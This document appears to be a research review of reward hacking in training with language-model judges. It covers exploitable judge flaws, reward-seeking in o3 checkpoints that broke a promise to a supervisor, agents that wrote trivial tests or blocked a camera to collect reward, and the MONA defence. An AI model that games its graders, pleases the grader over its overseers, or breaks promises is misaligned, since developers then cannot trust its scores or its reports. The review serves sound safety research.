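Judges that compare a mathematics answer with a reference sometimes accept answers containing no mathematics at all, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can tell before training which of these flaws a policy will exploit first. Their prediction rests on a quantity they call exposure:

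$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per update, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and $f$ is the share of such answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of undeserved rewards a pattern can expect per update. With 256 answers per update, as in the study, three invented patterns might compare like this:

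| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge wrongly accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 5% | 0.5 |

Pattern A should win, although B fools the judge more often and the policy writes C more often.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the judge's verdict was its only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. The researchers looked for 14 kinds of empty answer but found only 19 instances in 174,760 responses from the unmodified policy. So they briefly fine-tuned it on examples that included these patterns, with each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated the percentages so that every pattern was common in one starting policy and rare in another. This separates the effect of how often a policy initially produced a pattern from the effect of the judge's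 errors.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 updates each, with seven judges. In 12 runs, at least one pattern took hold, meaning its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by five percentage points or more and stayed up at the next check. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take hold in all 12. The pattern that fooled the judge most often was first in 6 of them, and the policy's most frequent pattern was first in 2.

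Twelve out of twelve is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs with planted patterns started from three fine-tuned policies. Two follow-ups strengthen the result. In six new runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one of them and either $p$ or $f$ alone predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule and correctly predicted its replacement in three.

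A judge's accuracy on normal responses did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9% accurate on normal responses, but policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in one run of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the empty patterns more than 60% of the time, while the original model accepted them 13% and 37% of the time. Normal answers contain almost none of these patterns, so measuring accuracy on normal answers does not reveal this difference.

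The timing also fits a simple account in which a pattern takes hold once it has earned enough undeserved rewards. Patterns earned between 234 and 804 of these before they took hold, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of updates this took. On this account, the unmodified policy was fairly safe. Its exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every empty answer, and collecting 300 rewards at that rate would take 10,000 updates. The study is good evidence about which flaw comes first once a policy has some tendency to produce it. It is much weaker evidence about how often an ordinary policy develops that tendency, and a larger policy may find patterns that nobody looked for.

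After one flaw in the judge is fixed, a policy can learn to exploit another. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern that had previously become dominant, another took its place only 10 and 20 updates later than the original had. In three of the six two-pattern runs, a pattern that the judge wrongly rewarded more often overtook the dominant one before training ended.

### Why a hard problem makes a mistake expensive

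All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no pattern took hold, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems. In seven of those pairs, a pattern took hold only on the hard set, and the reverse never happened.

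GRPO's normalisation explains most of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group and gives each accepted answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The average reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so an accepted answer has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if the judge accepts one answer in eight, and 0.38 if it accepts seven in eight. A lone accepted answer therefore pushes the policy seven times as hard as each of seven accepted answers, whether or not the judge was right to accept it. (The study's software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which multiplies all these advantages by 0.94.) Early in training, the judges that policies exploited accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of the answers to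 easy ones, so an accepted empty answer got about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem.

The judge also rejects some of the empty answers, and those rejections count against the pattern. If the judge accepts the pattern with probability $f$ and the policy's answers in general with probability $q_0$, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{f - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

With $f = 0.6$, this comes to +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of answers overall and −0.1 when it accepts 65%. Exploiting the same flaw is therefore well rewarded on hard problems but slightly worse than an honest attempt on easy ones. When weighted by how often the policy writes each pattern, the formula predicted which patterns would take hold even better than exposure did. It also explains the displacements. Once a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time fills most of a group, it is only average there,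 and a rival that the judge accepts 90% of the time starts to gain.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference in advantages, though the difference remained within a single collection. The finding still matters for dense ratings because a judge is most useful on problems where the outcome reward is nearly always zero, and its mistakes also have the most influence there.

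### Biases planted in a rubric

Empty answers are easy to recognise, but a policy that writes real answers and adds something the judge happens to like is harder to catch, because nobody knows what those answers would have scored without the addition. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by deliberately adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. Another checked for a single feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it detected that feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and tracked the two parts separately.

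The experiments tested four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, where the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The odds ratio in the table describes the first 60 updates, before any hacking began. It is above 1 if good answers had the feature more often than bad ones.

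| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Update at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the more strongly a feature correlated with good answers, the sooner the policy exploited it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, until it is common enough to earn the bonus regularly. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the policy exploited the features in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. A short run can therefore miss exploitation that would appear later. Someone who stopped the self-praise runs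 after 400 updates would have concluded that this bias was harmless.

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 updates. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the policy was less able to produce it. When the researchers asked the policy to use each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

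On a separate test of instruction following, policies trained with a planted bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below both the untrained policy (31.7) and a policy trained without the bias (33.3). On health questions, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same biases. If so, a developer who checks a judge-trained policy with another judge may see an improvement that isn't real.

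Reading training answers one at a time is also a weak defence. Monitors that did this missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early and late answers found it in all six, and identified when it began to within 20 updates on average. The test included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Errors about one answer

A policy could also pick up its judge's beliefs, both right and wrong, without exploiting the judge. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs with two main policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more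 likely than not to accept the answer.

Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. Some judges received only the question and the policy's answer, while others also received a reference answer. Some runs replaced the judge with an answer key or a grader with hand-set errors.

A judge's mistakes about single answers barely spread to new questions. The clearest test used a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a policy could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, as expected by chance. Results were similar with real judges. A judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the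 policy trained with it on training questions, but only 3 points more likely on new ones.

More surprisingly, little of the grader's knowledge carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained policy, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where they agreed least. Training with the answer key did slightly worse than this baseline, and training with a much stronger judge did about equally well. They estimate that the grader's knowledge corrected about one answer per hundred new questions. A reward can only favour answers that the policy already gives, and on a new question the policy can't consult the judge. It has to rely on its own confidence and whatever it has learned about that type of question.

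### Twelve verdicts about capitals

A policy readily generalizes its judge's mistakes about a type of question to new questions of that type. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. After 120 updates with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about these capitals, although none of them were in the training set. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals.

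This happened because of eleven verdicts. The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected all but one of those answers. At its usual threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain, so the researchers had raised the threshold until the judge accepted only the 35% of answers it rated above 0.98. The judge gave slightly lower probabilities to correct answers about former states than to other correct answers, and the higher threshold excluded nearly all of them. For example, it put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96, which was too low to be accepted.

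Suppose six of the eight attempts in a group answer "Rome" and two say "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", those six get an advantage of +0.58 and the two abstentions get −1.73. If it rejects "Rome", the signs flip, and the update pushes the policy strongly towards abstaining. The policy can't predict from a new question whether the judge would be at 0.96 or 0.99, but it can detect that the question is about a state that no longer exists.

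To confirm that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts and changed only those twelve. They used a milder threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. At the strict threshold, with a copy of another judge's verdicts, its refusals rose from 31% with none rejected to 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve. Qwen's refusals rose less, from 15% to 76%.

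The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. Another judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Llama could still answer most of the questions it had been refusing. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 95% of them. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many, so a developer watching the usual figures would have noticed nothing. Policies trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*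 reports a related problem from four test environments, in which normal performance sometimes held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common.

The same thing happened outside the hand-built capitals example, on questions asking which country something is in. In a test on 2,569 fresh questions, judge-trained versions of Llama refused 83% of the country questions they had been sure of and right about. The figure was 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Answer keys can also do harm. On one dataset, the key wrongly rejected more than a third of the correct answers, across all types of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended up refusing everything.

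### Five judges and one vote

Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem here. A majority vote of five judges, adjusted to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve decisive answers. The trained policies then refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. Although the judges came from different developers, their mistakes overlapped. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it between 76% and 88% of the time.

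Training without the judge worked better. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key for the question. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, policies trained this way scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than those trained with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. They refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals.

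Judges can still help. A much stronger judge scored 2.0 points higher than the policy's own vote, and a judge with the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher, though neither taught the policies to refuse the capitals. The vote also depends on the policy being reasonably calibrated. On one dataset, Qwen was right only half the time when 29 of its 32 samples agreed. Its own vote therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and it scored 3.4 points below the answer key until the researchers raised the cut-off to 27. A developer would need some labelled questions to detect this overconfidence.

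It matters that the vote was fixed before training began. Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, is a toy project that illustrates what can happen when the ratings change along with the policy. A small model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 during GRPO training, without being given any criteria. The 60 runs drifted in different directions. Some models came to claim feelings, and one learned to say that its answer deserved full marks.

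### From whole answers to single steps

All these studies rated whole answers, so applying their results to step ratings requires inference. Exposure is the easiest to apply, because it is only a count of opportunities. Suppose a policy makes 256 attempts per update, each with 50 steps. A judge that rates every step gives 12,800 ratings instead of 256. If one step in a thousand shows some pattern and the judge overrates it 60% of the time, the pattern receives about 8 undeserved ratings per update. A pattern equally rare among whole answers would receive about 0.15. The policy might therefore find patterns that it would never find with one rating per attempt, although each undeserved rating may also have less effect when it applies to only one step.

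The result about hard problems is relevant to VeriGate. It uses step scores only in groups where every attempt failed, so an overrated step is never compared with a correct solution. Step scores are usually graded rather than pass-or-fail, which should make a single extreme advantage less likely. But a judge that gave one step a high score and nearly all the others the same low score would still produce one.

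Yue and Vance's results suggest that developers should worry more about a judge's consistent errors than its isolated ones. If a judge underrates one particular deletion, the policy probably learns little from it. If it slightly underrates deletions in general, the policy may stop deleting code altogether, even where it can identify deletion as the right move, and the overall success rate may not reveal the problem. They also found that preferences about form spread easily. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An agent explains itself at almost every step, so it would have many chances to learn a judge's preferences about explanations.

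No one has tested whether this happens with agents. The factual questions had answers of a few words, and a penalty kept the policies close to their starting point. When the researchers tried a different task, about refusing requests, the judges' rejections didn't cluster in any category, so that task left the question open. Their remedy may not transfer to agents either, because 32 samples of an agent's next step will rarely match word for word. Rewards from comparing attempts may work better. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) found that agents working over many turns exploited two rewards that scored one attempt at a time, while rewards from comparing two attempts held up better.

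An outcome reward given alongside the ratings should also help, since an empty answer fails the mechanical check however highly the judge rates it. The policies in the studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Yue and Vance had no outcome reward.

A developer can run two tests before training the policy. One is to sample steps from the starting policy, have the judge rate them, and sort the overrated ones by how often they occur. The other is to take steps that a reliable check shows to be good and count the judge's low ratings by type of step.

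### Learning to please the grader

Exploiting a particular flaw in the grader is a narrow skill. A policy might instead learn the more general skill of predicting what the grader will reward and doing that. Its behaviour then matches that of a policy that aims to do what the developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The behaviour differs when the grader is wrong or absent.

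Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it by cause and effect: a model is reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes what it does. The researchers, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, developed a way to measure it. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader likes behaviour $f$ and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is how often each copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

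$$R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader over the other party. The documents have to mention both parties because, in early trials that mentioned only the grader, models treated the different authorities as all wanting the same thing. A change in behaviour could therefore have been an attempt to serve users.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify whom each was trained to please. It worked for the grader and leadership models. The model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations, possibly because the original model already did.

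They then tested checkpoints from a run that trained o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and can complete the job only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
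|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it saw any of the documents as it did after being told that the grader rewards finishing. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it honest. This is hardly reassuring, because its honesty then depends on what it believes about its grader.

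The same trend appeared in harmless choices about coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models chose what the grader preferred more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some evaluations and doubtful in others. Højmark and colleagues considered more mundane explanations, such as later checkpoints having learned the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

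A policy that learns to exploit its judge in one way may also learn to do so in others. Training on reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that another group had trained to cheat on tests. The same comparison with Kimi K2.5 gave 2 and 15 points.

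But vigji (2026), in the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the reward-seeking result in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. This suggests that the outcome depends on how developers train the model and for how long, though one null result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding.

One argument for expecting reward-seeking to grow is that it works on every kind of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training may reinforce widely applicable habits of thought in more situations. Suppose 10,000 training updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task can gain from only 100 updates, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can gain from all 10,000, so the habit can start out much rarer and still become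 more common. *Physics of RL* concludes from a toy mathematical model that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments more quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. They aim to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

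This worry isn't specific to language-model judges. Højmark and colleagues think outcome-based training is the main cause, and the grader in their documents is an automated code checker, so going back to sparse verifiable rewards wouldn't avoid it. Step ratings could make it worse, though. Each programming task has its own tests, but a developer may use one judge, with one set of preferences, to rate every step of every task, so learning those preferences would raise the reward across all of them. Step ratings could also reduce the problem if accurate ratings for sound steps made guessing about the grader unnecessary. To settle this, researchers could train the same starting model once with step ratings and once with the outcome reward alone, then use the contrastive measurement to see which version sides more with its grader.

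## Can ratings replace the outcome reward?

An agent with a good enough judge doesn't need an outcome reward. An action value includes the rewards the agent can expect later, so if the judge's ratings are accurate action values, the agent can take the highest-rated action at each step and ignore all later rewards. But an outcome reward can correct some of a judge's mistakes, which is a good reason to keep it.

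In the finish-or-wait task, a perfect judge rates finishing at 1 and waiting at 0.9, so an agent that maximises each rating separately finishes at once. The same ratings made an agent wait forever when it added them up over the whole attempt. The first agent doesn't wait because it ignores the rating it would get at the next step when choosing what to do now. Yuan and colleagues' puzzle experiments showed that maximising each rating separately can work in practice when the scores are accurate.

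If the judge wrongly rates waiting at 1.2, the agent waits, returns to the same state, gets the same rating and waits again. With an outcome reward, an attempt that happened to finish would earn 1 and one that kept waiting would earn 0, so training would favour finishing. With ratings alone, finishing by chance gets 1, less than the 1.2 for waiting, so training makes the agent finish even less often. The judge only has to overrate waiting by a little more than 0.1 for this to happen.

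### When the outcome reward is the problem

The case for accepting this risk is that outcome rewards can be wrong too. Suppose the agent has a third option of disabling the program that checks its work. This earns no reward, but the agent can then submit an empty file for a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for finishing honestly, so an agent trained on the outcome reward will learn this plan if it ever tries it.

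A judge that assumes the agent will keep working honestly would rate disabling the checker at 0.9, the same as waiting, because it wastes a turn. An agent that maximises the ratings would then finish the task. This works even if the judge doesn't recognise the trick, as long as it rates the first step as having no benefit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. They divide reward hacking into two kinds:

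- In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an undesired action that receives a high reward. An example is a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly.
- In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of the steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own. Disabling the checker and then handing in an empty file is an example.

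MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) aims to prevent only multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be harder to detect than single-step reward hacking. Over several steps, an agent has more possible strategies, can interfere with how people evaluate its later steps, and can reach situations that people don't understand.

### Immediate reward plus approval

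An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent learns to choose the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment, and $r^A$ is the approval reward, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The judge can be a person or a language model. The optimisation is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the judge.

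In the finish-or-wait task, finishing gets an immediate reward of 1 and an approval of 0, because nothing follows it. Waiting gets an immediate reward of 0 and an approval of 0.9. The outcome reward therefore still trains the action that directly earns it, but it no longer affects any earlier action. Adding the two also makes sense only if approval is in the same units as the reward. If the judge used a scale from 0 to 10 and gave waiting a 7, that approval would far outweigh the reward of 1 for finishing.

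Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the task's own reward. They also prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the finish-or-wait task, even approval based on an expert who always waits can train an agent that finishes. That expert never receives any reward, so the approval for waiting is 0, while finishing has an immediate reward of 1.

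MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, but each step is rated as if the expert will take over afterward. If a plan needs two unusual steps and the expert would never take the second, the first gets no approval. This blocks the plan to disable the checker, but it would also block an excellent plan with the same structure.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

The central theorem uses a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action.

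For a MONA agent, such paths run only through the state that the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. The proof is short, because later rewards don't count towards the MONA agent's current choice.

The theorem describes what training rewards, which doesn't fully determine what a model does. A model might pursue goals it acquired in some other way, or take the first step of a hack because that step looks useful for another reason. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising.

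### Why the judge mustn't see how things turned out

MONA is meant to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, so the judge should not see the result of an attempt. If the judge saw that disabling the checker led to a reward of 2 and rated that action highly for that reason, the later reward would reinforce the action, just as in ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

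| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The judge predicts how it would complete the task itself after the action | Rules out plans that the judge couldn't carry out |
| The judge predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose benefit the judge can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May forecast a high reward without revealing that the agent will get it by cheating |
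| The judge completes the task in a simulator or the real environment | The agent may learn to steer the judge into completing a hack |
| The agent completes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent completes the task in the real environment | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second source, a prediction of the action's usefulness, to be the right choice in many cases. A prompted language-model judge also provides such a prediction if it sees only the history and the proposed action. In the theorem's diagram, approval can depend on the state the action directly produces, so it would probably be safe to show the judge the next screen after a click, but not the end of the attempt.

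These restrictions rule out some of the most accurate ways to estimate action values. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't use Math-Shepherd, because Math-Shepherd's labels come from sampled continuations. The same objection applies to Setlur and colleagues' provers. A developer who wants MONA's protection has to rely on predicted action values, even when it might be possible to measure them.

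Farquhar and colleagues tested the danger directly in a separate two-step text task. They had a frozen model complete the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as approval for that step. Multi-step reward hacking returned even though the frozen model wasn't the one being trained, because the agent learned to steer it.

### Ten copies of an easy test

In one of MONA's main experiments, a language model helps measure its own performance. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a description of a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of those tests that the program passes. Developers might rely on this setup for complex work that they can't fully check themselves.

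A second copy of the model judges the tests. Each test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions don't include checking whether the tests cover the whole problem. The average rating counts a tenth as much as the program's reward, which also drops by 0.002 for every character of code.

Suppose the agent's program would pass six of ten demanding tests but all ten trivial ones. Writing trivial tests then raises the program's reward by 0.4, and the agent would lose only 0.05 even if the judge halved its rating of the tests. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the program's later reward, so it favours trivial tests, whereas MONA credits that step only with the judge's rating. The two methods were otherwise identical, including their rewards, so the experiment isolates the effect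 of crediting the earlier step with the later reward.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems. After 300 to 400 updates, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but the ordinary agents' tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a string, one ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. A MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

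After about 500 updates, the ordinary agents were clearly cheating. On a list-sorting problem, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. This used eight fewer characters than calling Python's sorting function, which increased the reward by 0.016. Later the ordinary agents settled on an even simpler strategy of repeating one test and returning a constant.

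The MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests, so a developer who saw only the measured reward would have picked the worse agents. Both kinds of agent tried easy tests during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come merely from its agents never discovering them.

It is less clear why the MONA agents didn't write easy tests anyway, since an easy test can be correct. Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this in the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner replied that nothing in the training pushes the agent towards easy tests, and that the judge probably also gives higher ratings to thorough tests, although its instructions mention only correctness. The researchers never tried a reward for correctness alone.

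This matters because a judge that is strict about correctness might favour easy tests, where the agent makes fewer mistakes. The MONA agent's whole-sentence tests contained several wrong answers. So MONA may have worked here partly because the judge had a helpful bias, and a developer can't count on a judge's biases being helpful.

The task is also somewhat artificial. The model was already so good at such problems that training would have had little to improve, so the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but struggled to get multi-step training to work with the language models of the time.

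### Blocking the camera

Another of MONA's experiments uses a small grid, usually 4 × 4, where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box falling in, or after 50 moves. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both into the hole for about twice the intended reward.

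To calculate approval, the researchers trained an expert that pushes in only one box, and scored each move by the reward this expert could expect afterwards. The expert never exploits a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earns no extra approval. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time learned to push in a single box. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it eventually learned to block the camera.

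They then added random noise to the approval, which made some moves look better or worse than they were. A one-step agent did the job less reliably, much like the agent whose judge rates waiting at 1.2. When the agent optimised over more steps, the environment's reward corrected some of these errors, but with too many steps the agent cheated again. Lindner told Filan that roughly 5 to 15 steps worked well with noisy approval. The safe range shrank as the noise increased, because the agent needed more steps to overcome the errors but could still discover the cheat in about the same number of steps.

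When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely optimise over more steps. But a developer wouldn't know how many steps an undiscovered hack needs, and would have to guess cautiously. Optimising over more steps doesn't guarantee more reward, either. In one example from the paper, the rewards along one path are +1, −10 and +100, and along the other −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and earns −91.

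Random noise is also a mild kind of error, as Lindner acknowledged, and he considers systematic bias more of a problem. Whether a bias could reward the first steps of a hack is an open question. Yue and Vance's results on factual questions give some reason for concern, since their policies learned a judge's consistent errors far more readily than its isolated ones.

### A cheaper overseer that didn't cheat or succeed

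In practice, nobody has a perfect expert to supply the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace the expert with a learned overseer. Heath used sample attempts to train two small models to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Pushed in one box as intended |
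|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not a new training experiment. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the grid experiment, without neural networks.

The last row is much weaker evidence because it comes from a single run of 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the zero may only mean that the agent had learned very little. With longer training, it might have learned either the task or how to cheat.

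The learned overseer also had an advantage that MONA is meant to do without, because one of the overseer's two models had learned to recognise cheating. A fairer test would use an overseer that has never seen the hack and train the agent for as long as the original experiments did.

### Won't the agent just learn to please the judge?

An agent rewarded for actions that look good may learn to make them look good without making them useful. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does nothing to prevent this. In the test-writing task, for example, some agents wrote programs that recognised each of their ten tests and returned the expected answer, until the researchers added the penalty for long programs.

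They reply that a single step is easier to oversee because it gives the agent fewer ways to deceive the judge and starts from a situation the judge still understands. They recommend combining MONA with better methods for checking individual steps, and keeping each step small enough for the judge to evaluate accurately.

This is a reasonable argument for preferring one kind of failure to another, but a policy can still fool a judge with a single step. Lyu and colleagues' policies learned to win approval with single answers that contained no mathematics. The damage also depends on whether the judge keeps making the same mistake. If it approves a click on the wrong link, it can still approve going back at the next step, so the agent loses only a little time, but if it approves waiting every time, the agent never finishes.

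A subtler objection, which Filan traces to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, is that a judge can be misled by its own prediction of an action's consequences. Suppose an agent writes the first paragraph of a book. The judge predicts that the finished book will sell well and approves the paragraph, without noticing that the book would be propaganda. Its approval rewards the first step of a bad plan, even though the judge hasn't observed any outcome.

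Lindner agreed that a policy like this could earn the highest possible approval. He thinks training is unlikely to find one, because every step towards it would have to earn more approval than the alternatives, and the early steps of a hack usually look odd or pointless.

Filan responded that this defence fails when the judge can tell that a plan will produce an impressive result but can't tell that the agent will get it by cheating. A judge that doesn't foresee the hack has no reason to approve of its first step, and a judge that fully understands the hack will disapprove. Lindner conceded that a prediction market could behave in the way Filan described, but couldn't think of many plausible stories in which a person would.

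Filan suggested an example in which an agent might hand the work to another program or company that is good at achieving whatever goal it receives. The judge can see that the goal is sensible and that the helper will probably achieve it, but doesn't know how. Lindner said that the team had no general solution. The example has become more relevant as agents increasingly delegate work to other agents. It also means that a more capable judge isn't always safer, since it may get good at forecasting results before it can spot how the agent gets them.

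### What a predictable agent gives up

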